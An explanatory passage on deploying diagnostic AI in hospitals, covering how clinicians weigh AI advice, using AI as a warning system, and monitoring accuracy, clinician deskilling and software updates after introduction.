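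*Third annual transplant AI symposium* (2026) describes a study by Pranav Rajpurkar's team in which AI assistance did not improve the average accuracy of 227 radiologists, because they gave the AI's answers too little weight. Rajpurkar proposes that the AI read the cases it is confident about and that clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's advice only when they are unsure.

The fictional AI is best suited to giving warnings. If it flagged every pneumonia diagnosis the clinician made in a patient it classified as healthy, it would flag at least 18 of the clinician's 30 false alarms for pneumonia and at most eight correct diagnoses. A warning should only prompt a second look, because a few of the flagged patients might have an embolism that both the AI and the clinician missed.

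PULSE's error profile can help clinicians decide which of its answers to question. It suggested cancer too readily, for example when a patient's calcium was high because of long immobility. But it also identified rare inherited disorders, such as Liddle syndrome, that residents had not considered.

### What to monitor after introduction

A hospital should first watch its mix of patients, because a larger share of the AI's alerts will be false if more of the people it assesses are healthy. The hospital should therefore track sensitivity for each disease and the false-alarm rate among healthy people, as well as how often alerts are correct.

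Clinicians' habits change too. The hospital can detect this by asking clinicians, in a random sample of cases, to record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. If those first answers get worse, clinicians may be losing skill or making less effort. If only the final answers get worse, they may be deferring too much to the AI. The sample has to include cases where the clinician and the AI agree, and the hospital has to follow up those patients, because reviewing only disagreements would miss cases where both made the same error.

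*Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection* (2026) describes an emergency department that switched its AI on and off on alternating days during routine work and counted how many diagnoses needed revision the next day. The department revised the diagnosis in 8.6% of 405 examinations without AI and 5.7% of 262 with it, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.24). Confirming a difference of that size would take about 1,200 examinations in each group. The count also leaves out any fracture that the second reviewer missed.

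Software updates need a separate check because a new version can be more accurate on average and still help clinicians less, if more of its errors fall on patients whom they also misdiagnose. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* recommends repeating the audit after every major change and naming people with the authority to pause the system. Repeating the whole audit would be expensive, but a hospital could keep the cases from the first one, along with the clinicians' unaided answers, and run each new version on those cases. This would quickly show whether the software and the clinicians now had more errors in common on those cases, although the hospital would have to add recent patients periodically to keep the set representative.
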